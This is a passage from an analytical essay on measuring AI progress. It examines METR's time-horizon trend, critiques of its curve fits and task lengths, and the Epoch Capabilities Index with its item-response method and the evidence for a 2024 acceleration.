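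That result is weaker evidence for a particular growth rate than it seems. A five-hour horizon would grow to 6.4 hours in two and a half months if it doubled every seven months, and to 7.7 hours if it doubled every four. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes both figures.

The interval is so wide because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated. On 8 May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Differences between models beyond that point are therefore not good evidence that the trend is continuing or bending.

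### Four curves through the same results

The choice of curve creates a real case of Goodman's riddle. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the Time Horizon 1.1 results with a Bayesian item response model, which estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. Moss tried four curves for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic and a power law, which both allow faster-than-exponential growth; and a saturating curve, which levels off.

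All four fitted about equally well and differed only slightly in how well they predicted results left out of the fit. The table gives the mean date at which the horizon reaches two thresholds, with 95% credible intervals.

| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
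| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves give dates ten months apart for the first threshold and more than two and a half years apart for the second. Each interval assumes its curve is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to choose. Moss adds that the intervals are too narrow even if the curve is correct, because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

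These rivals are more troubling than "grue" because none of them is contrived. Goodman would choose exponential growth as the best entrenched predicate, since METR and its readers have projected it most often. But those projections have a mixed record, because the seven-month doubling time was too slow for the models that followed.

METR staff replied that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the other curves probably would not fit the earlier trend well. They guessed that a straight line and a slightly faster-than-linear power law would fit the whole period best. That would rule out the saturating curve and the quadratic.

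Moss then refitted all four curves to the full data and found that they still performed almost equally well. The older models introduced a visible kink, which is hard to fit with any single smooth curve. Moss doubts that such early results are useful for forecasting at all. Their usefulness depends on whether the same causes have driven progress throughout. If developers began improving models in a new way around 2024, the results from 2019 to 2023 mainly reflect a process that has since changed, and adding them does not make the data more informative about 2028.

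METR prefers an exponential because, in the original data, it fitted much better than either a constant gain in hours or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a levelling-off curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of such a curve looks exponential, and METR notes that small changes in the data would then give very different estimates of the ceiling. The absence of a slowdown so far is therefore weak evidence about when one might come.

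There is also a theoretical argument for faster growth. An AI system that could do anything a person can do would have an unlimited horizon, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before such a system existed. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the 2025 paper, called this a good argument in a January 2026 note for METR, but warned that there is little data on how fast growth would accelerate. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing the assumed rate of acceleration alone can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

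### How firm are the individual horizons?

Alexander Barry tested the statistical method for METR in March 2026, focusing on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. In one test, Barry changed the model's record to show it passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed record was strictly better than the real one, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but Opus 4.6 failed a few of them. Fitting those failures made the curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours, where failures could have pulled the far end of the curve down. With the short failures removed, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Only Opus 4.6 showed a large fall in its 50% horizon,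 probably because it was closest to the limit of the suite.

Barry also calculated horizons from the private tasks alone, leaving out the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench problems, which are all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had never solved.

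This pattern could suggest contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems of this kind. Barry suspects the result shows how much a handful of long tasks can affect the estimate.

The task lengths are uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, so this noise probably inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

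Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published intervals, and Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous record.

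The 80% horizons are even less certain. Moss initially argued that METR's figures were about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hardest ones pull down the average success rate. METR staff replied that their curve already includes all the tasks at each length, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR was measuring only tasks of typical difficulty. Their estimates still differ widely. For what was probably Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's analysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and five minutes for a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR used a definition similar to Moss's and got horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models.

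### Why the doubling time is firmer

Errors in the horizons matter less for the trend if they affect every model equally. Suppose METR's contractors take twice as long as the professionals a company would normally employ. Correcting for this would halve every task length and therefore every horizon, but the doubling time would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) confirmed this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

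However, an error that grows with task length would change the slope. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If METR has overestimated the length of the eight-hour tasks by a factor of two and measured the one-hour tasks correctly, the true rise is from one hour to four, which is two doublings, or one every six months. In this hypothetical case, this bias alone accounts for most of the difference between the recent rate and the long-run one.

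Such a bias is possible because METR rarely has timings for its longest tasks. According to one comment on Moss's analysis, only about five out of 30 had a successful human attempt. Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that a systematic error in the estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may also have assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data needed to check. More skilled people would finish sooner, which would make the hard tasks look too short and the growth look too slow.

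### Does human time explain the exponential?

Some critics accept the measurements but question what the exponential trend shows about AI. They suggest that the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. For example, four problems, each harder than the last by an equal step, might take a person six minutes, one hour, ten hours and 100 hours. A model that advanced one step a year would make steady progress in difficulty, but its time horizon would grow tenfold every year.

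In symbols, the suggestion is that

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability),

where the ability is that of the person doing the task. Research on human testing gives it some support. Completion times usually follow a roughly log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, and an abler person tends to be faster by a constant factor. Barry found that a log-normal pattern also describes the variation among METR's contractors reasonably well.

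Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model estimates each AI's ability from its passes and fails across the whole suite. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), so the same results can be plotted as a fairly steady rise in ability or as exponential growth in time horizons.

Whether to describe the horizon in hours or doublings depends on the question. Hours may matter directly to an employer deciding which tasks to hand over, but they are a poor measure of how much better one model is than another. The horizon rose from about five hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have been a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Critics take this as evidence that the horizon needs some other scale before anyone can read it as capability. The increase was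 about 1.3 doublings, which is large for two and a half months but not absurd.

The trend can still predict time horizons under the human-time explanation. The forecast of the next doubling is the same whether one attributes the exponential to the models or to the way human time grows with difficulty. But under the human-time explanation, the forecast also depends on the relation between human time and difficulty continuing to hold for longer tasks.

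Nguyen and Fithian found that the relation between human time and difficulty for an AI already breaks down over part of the present range. METR assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, whereas Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relation from the data. Difficulty rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but it hardly changed between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. They see no reason why new, longer tasks must follow the old relation. In another flat stretch, a small improvement in ability would produce a huge increase in the horizon, and a steep stretch would have the opposite effect.

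### The bend and the join between task sets

The acceleration around 2024 may be partly due to how METR assembled the suite. As models improved, the tasks that separated the best models from the rest changed from the quick actions in SWAA to the longer projects in HCAST. The chart therefore resembles a series that joins two tests, and critics have suggested that the acceleration comes from joining them.

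The argument depends on discrimination, meaning how sharply a task separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones. A long task often requires many steps in a row to go right. As with exact-match scores on long answers, a small gain in the success rate per step can produce a much larger gain on the whole task. A constant rate of improvement would therefore appear to speed up as models mastered the short tasks and began to succeed at the long ones.

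This account fits the fact that the share of the suite the best models solve began to rise faster at around 25%, roughly where the SWAA tasks run out. It also explains why Opus 4.6's horizon fell by three hours when Barry removed its failures on short tasks. If success falls slowly with length among the short tasks and quickly among the long ones, a single logistic curve fitted to both will have a slope somewhere in between. With the short failures removed, the curve can follow the steeper pattern.

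Neither observation proves that the bend is an artefact. Developers were also using more RL on problems with checkable answers when the first models to solve many HCAST tasks arrived, and this training would be expected to help most with long programming tasks. *METR Time Horizons* links the recent speed to the growth of RL and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL accounts for a sizable share of spending on compute. The bend could be partly an artefact and partly a result of the growth of RL.

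These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the join caused the bend, the underlying rate of improvement never changed, and the recent slope should continue for as long as new tasks resemble those in HCAST. If a rapid increase in RL caused it, the slope should fall when the increase slows. A further set of tasks with its own level of discrimination could bend the line again without any change in the models. Testing models from before and after 2024 on a single family of tasks, with lengths from seconds to hours, could separate these effects.

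### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software, using nine existing benchmarks. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on scientific questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, with doubling times of two to six months. None of these tests contains SWAA's short actions, so they provide independent support for the fast recent rate. They provide much less evidence about the bend, because few of them have results from the earlier, slower period.

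Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A statement such as "AI has a 12-hour time horizon" is therefore incomplete without the type of task.

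Time horizon is not a meaningful measure in some domains. On one test of video understanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. This would not mean that the model could do 17 hours of human work, because people can skip through a long video to find an answer, and a question about an hour of film may need no more steps than one about a short clip.

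Price is no better a measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with price, though one would expect expensive jobs to take longer and be harder for an AI. Several months later, Kwa still did not know why. In such cases, METR reports the plain success rate and leaves out the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

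Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear goals and require no knowledge of a particular company's code. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or an outside contractor, who would often need much longer than someone familiar with the project. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

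Task selection is also a problem. METR mostly builds tasks that current models cannot do but that models might manage within a year or two. Any task that a program can mark is also suitable for RL, so developers can train on very similar ones. Kwa acknowledges that this makes it hard to design tasks that do not overstate performance in ordinary work. It is fairly safe to project the line to new automatically marked software tasks for a short period, but a projection to a programmer's whole job needs a separate argument.

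A 50% horizon also doesn't show which tasks people can safely delegate. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no marking errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

### Beyond the old suite

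It is unclear what a time horizon of months or years means. Most projects that take people that long involve colleagues and managers, but the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 involve neither. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who receives regular feedback, or could do the whole job alone. The existing tasks can't answer this because none requires repeated exchanges with a human. People who extrapolate the trend can therefore disagree about what the horizon measures as well as how fast it grows.

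METR updated its task suite in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on publicly available models and abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and development (R&D). According to the paper's full title, these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, describes the new tasks as estimated to take humans far longer and, in some cases, as more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

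Models did less well on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that task length leaves out an important factor, which is whether a program can check the answer. Developers can use RL much more easily on tasks with checkable answers than on other tasks that take an expert just as long. A line fitted to checkable tasks could keep rising while progress on choosing a research direction follows a different curve.

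METR has also tried a measure based on money, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and human workers achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the humans on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. This measure corrects two weaknesses METR sees in the time horizon, which scores each attempt only as a pass or a fail and does not fully specify how much the agent may spend.

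The first trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave AI agents a March 2026 version of the program, which trained the model in about 86 seconds. After runs that cost more than $10,000, METR estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

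These results cannot extend the old chart because they come from one contest and use a different unit. They also depend on an uncertain estimate of human costs and on a way of running the agents that METR considers inefficient. The measure suits problems where progress is fairly smooth and easy to verify, so it doesn't suit much of AI research. It also assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do. If agents outperformed people at every budget, the two curves would never cross and the expenditure horizon would be undefined.

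## One capability score from many benchmarks

METR's time horizon comes from a single suite of tasks, nearly all of them in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research institute Epoch AI, gives each model a single score based on a much wider set of tests, including mathematics, science questions, chess puzzles, computer use and creative writing. If a general capability drives models' scores on many tests, the index may support predictions about tests it does not contain. But if the index only summarises the tests Epoch included, a different selection could have produced a different trend.

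### How the index works

The method comes from item response theory (IRT), which Moss also applied to METR's results. Educational researchers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams, since a mark of 70% could mean a strong student or an easy exam. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

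*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is its discrimination. The function σ is the logistic curve, which METR also uses. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with *α* = 1. Inverting the equation gives ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 and ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.99. The first model is about two units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is about one unit below it, so they are about three units apart. If *α* were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

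Benchmarks can be equally difficult but differ in how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model must therefore gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

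Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates all of them together from the scores. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible pairs. Models that have taken several benchmarks provide the links between them. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Before fitting, Epoch rescales multiple-choice results so that guessing counts as zero, and corrects for known faults in the tests. (The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its three easier tiers.)

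The score's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The calculation uses no release dates, so the rise in scores over time is an empirical finding, as it is with METR's horizons.

### Evidence for a common factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single factor, *g*, or general intelligence. In human test batteries, one component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

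AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Another passage on the same page gives these two figures the other way round.)

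Much of this agreement could come from the passage of time. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both every year. If the year accounts for three quarters of the variation in each score, the scores will have a correlation of 0.75, about what Epoch found. Epoch gives the example of METR's time horizons, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order.

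Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance, and its weights on the main benchmarks were all positive and fairly even. Epoch filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar cases, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

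The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, but it is easy to interpret. Models score high on it if they are good at office tasks and operating a computer, and low if they are good at video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

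Other researchers have counted the factors differently. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three in language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed in 2024 that a few components explain much of the variation in scores. Within certain model families, these components rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute.

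Comparing models from the same period removes most of the effect of time and makes the single ranking less stable. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. An index with enough additional software tests would have put Fable 5.1 first overall.

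In one test on data left out of the index, the 2025 version's capability estimates predicted the logarithms of METR's time horizons well, with an *R*² of 0.85. The *R*² for scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 0.75. Here too, some of the agreement arises because both quantities rise with time, but the index predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks with enough data to compare.

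### What could make the scores rise together

Positive correlations do not require a common ability. In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues demonstrated this with a model of human development in which separate abilities help one another to grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. With two abilities, development in this model ends at the point where

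*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *m x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *m x*₁.

*K*₁ and *K*₂ are the levels the two abilities would reach alone, and *m* is how strongly each ability raises the other. Solving the equations gives *x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *mK*₂)/(1 − *m*²), and the same for *x*₂ with the subscripts swapped. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the final abilities have a correlation of 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.55 when *m* is 0.3. Factor analysis would find a general factor in these data, although nothing in the model corresponds to one.

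Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, had proposed another mechanism in 1916. Suppose each test draws on 60 of 100 independent skills, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6.

Training compute is at least one known common cause for AI models. Within each LLaMA family, Meta trained several sizes of model by the same recipe, and estimated capability rose with the logarithm of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on average, or roughly nine points on today's index. This is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because Meta changed the scale of training and kept the recipe.

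But a common cause of many skills need not be a single ability inside the model. Better nutrition makes children both taller and heavier, without height and weight being the same trait. A model trained with more compute may learn many separate skills at once, as in Michaud's theory of scaling.

Epoch AI describes two possibilities, a deep world and a contingent world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of them. AlphaGo fits the contingent world, since it played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models overtook specialised systems on many language tasks just by learning to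 predict text, which fits the deep world.

The Claudiness component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. A better test would use a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had trained for. Scores that followed the index would favour the deep world. Outsiders have trouble finding such a skill because they do not know what the training data contained.

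A forecaster can extrapolate the index in either world as long as developers keep investing in every skill. The two worlds differ if budgets shrink or if the forecast concerns a skill that nobody is paying to improve. That skill should still improve with the rest in the deep world, but it may not in the contingent one. For now, general capability is a natural kind in Slater's permissive sense, a stable cluster that supports prediction, and compute is one of its causes. Researchers have not shown that it is a single ability.

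### Are ten points always ten points?

The index can reveal an acceleration only if it is an interval scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls it linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) objects that the intervals come from the curve Epoch assumed. IQ has the same problem. Test designers convert each person's rank into a position on a bell curve, so the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 by convention.

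The assumed curve is called the link function because it links scores to capability. The table compares two link functions for a benchmark with *α* = 1, the logistic curve and a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%.

| Change in score | Capability gain, logistic curve | Capability gain, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.90 | 0.10 |

The two gains are equal on the straight line, but the second is nearly five times the first on the logistic curve. The scores provide little evidence about which is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted both curves to the full data. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variance and the logistic curve 86.4%, and they did about equally well in cross-validation.

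Lewis considers the choice of link function a fairly minor problem for the broad picture. A model's index score correlates at about 0.97 with its rank among all models, so most reasonable curves would produce similar charts. Finer comparisons, such as whether one upgrade was bigger than another, are less certain.

Equal intervals have a firmer basis if every benchmark has the same discrimination, because a given gain in capability then raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every benchmark. This special case is called the Rasch model, and it resembles the Elo ratings used in chess. But these log-odds describe success on benchmark questions, which is not the same as being good at the subject. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test has 2.25 times the odds of success of someone who gets four, but that doesn't make the first person 2.25 times as good at mathematics.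 Mokken scaling assumes only that abler models tend to do better, so it produces only an ordering. The ECI falls between the Rasch model and Mokken scaling, since it allows discrimination to differ between benchmarks but assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape.

### Tests chosen to separate current models

Lewis sees a bigger problem in the feedback loop between benchmarks and models, which resembles Hacking's looping effect. Designers write tests that current models can partly solve, and Epoch prefers tests that are unsaturated and widely used, so the tests behind the score change as the models do.

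Suppose true progress halves every year, and each year's new benchmark covers half as wide a range of ability as the last. The best model would still climb from 20% to 80% on the newest test each year. Anyone who assumed the tests all covered equally wide ranges would wrongly infer steady progress. The slope *α* can correct this error if enough models have taken both old and new tests. The correction also assumes that all the benchmarks have curves of the same shape.

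Epoch's method uses one overall score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index, even if every model's answers stayed the same. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and suggests using results on individual questions, which are unavailable for many benchmarks.

Even so, the trend does not depend on a few tests. The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year in the 2025 analysis. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random group of benchmarks each time, the median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks on which leading developers had published their own results with benchmarks those developers had ignored. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

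These checks are evidence against gerrymandering by a handful of benchmarks. They cannot detect a bias that all the benchmarks share, because those left after each random deletion were also written to test then-current models.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The first analysis found a break in the index's trend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. But on simulated data with no acceleration, the same method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

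Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined the question more carefully, using four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric. In the formulas for these curves, *t* is time and the other letters are constants to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
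|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
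| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Growth by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite at date *t*₀ |

Epoch fitted each curve to the early results, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation to the early set and repeated this. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors in predicting the next six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only record-setting models or including every major numbered release, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held for all four versions of the data.

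Three of the four metrics gave strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictions came from the reasoning split, in which reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The fourth metric, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in RL. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a break in the trend.

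Testing on later data does not remove hindsight, because Epoch included a separate curve for reasoning models knowing that they had arrived. Nobody could have drawn that curve before OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. But the split follows a real change in how developers train models, unlike the arbitrary date in "grue". Epoch notes that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes from the same few months, including heavier RL and more computation spent on each answer.

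### Sharper tests as a rival explanation

Lewis proposes that new benchmarks produced at least some of the apparent acceleration. Many benchmarks that have appeared since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. On average, they discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. As they entered the index, its definition of general capability may have shifted towards those skills.

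Suppose general knowledge improves by 10 points a year throughout, while reasoning improves by 10 points a year before 2024 and 20 afterwards. An index that weights general knowledge at 80% and reasoning at 20% would speed up from 10 points a year to 12. If new tests raise the weight of reasoning to 60%, the later rate becomes 16. Two of the six extra points come from the models' faster improvement in reasoning, measured at the original weights, and the other four come from the change in weights.

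In this example, the tilt enlarges an acceleration but cannot create one. If both skills had kept improving at 10 points a year, no choice of weights would have changed the total. Lewis's explanation is therefore compatible with a real speed-up in reasoning, but it casts doubt mainly on the claim that capability in general sped up. Epoch similarly cautions that the three accelerating metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

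Lewis offers the other metrics as partial support. WeirdML is a single test with low discrimination, so nothing about it changed in 2024, and it shows no bend. Epoch's explanation, that RL has not targeted the skills WeirdML tests, accounts for the missing bend equally well. In the mathematics index, the one test from before 2024 discriminates 30% to 40% less sharply than the later ones, and the bend looks smaller than in the ECI, though Lewis admits that seeing a smaller bend may be wishful thinking.

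Another test is when the bend occurred at different companies. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models kept their earlier pace until late 2025 and then roughly doubled it. Epoch AI's published scores fit this account. Anthropic gained about 12 points a year from Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), then about 22 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

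If newer tests had stretched one part of the scale, every company's line should have bent at the same score. OpenAI's bent at around 130 and Anthropic's at around 147. OpenAI's o3 had reached that higher score in April 2025, and OpenAI's line did not bend again there. A stretched scale therefore cannot explain both bends. A tilt towards reasoning could still have enlarged each one, if the two companies scaled up reasoning training at different times. nostalgebraist suspects that they did, and that Anthropic's bend is the same speed-up happening later rather than a sign that AI had begun to accelerate AI research.

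The three metrics are not independent, which makes their agreement less persuasive. The ECI includes WeirdML and three of the tests used in the separate mathematics index. Epoch's current list of ECI inputs, which is more recent than the April study, also includes METR's time horizons. The time horizon may have its own artefact in 2024, where one set of tasks replaces another. The mathematics index and the time horizon share few if any tasks, so together they are better evidence than either alone, but the ECI adds little.

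A cleaner test would give models from before and after 2024 the same broad set of questions, with enough easy and hard ones to separate all the models. The weights in the score would then stay fixed. Researchers could run this test today on any older models still available.

### Recent scores and past forecasts

Since September 2024, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The best score went from 136.6 for o1-mini to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra then reached 166. In November, Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

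The same newsletter gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 169, not 166. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. This three-point revision equals more than two months of progress at the recent rate.

Scores from Anthropic's own version of the index are not directly comparable with Epoch's. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's scores of 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 186.3 for an unreleased model. Plotting the 186.3 on Epoch's chart would exaggerate the latest gain, because Anthropic's version scores Fable 5.2 about five points higher than Epoch's does. In spring 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) noted that Claude Mythos Preview looked on trend when outsiders converted its score to Epoch's scale, but about four months ahead of trend on Anthropic's. Todd guessed that Anthropic's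 version contains more coding and agentic tasks. A commenter replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data, in which case the choice of tests could not explain the difference.

Straight-line forecasts from the trend have tended to be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. That cutoff, just before reasoning models took over, was a deliberate worst case. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, the index would have risen from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to about 144 in November 2026, 30 points below the actual figure.

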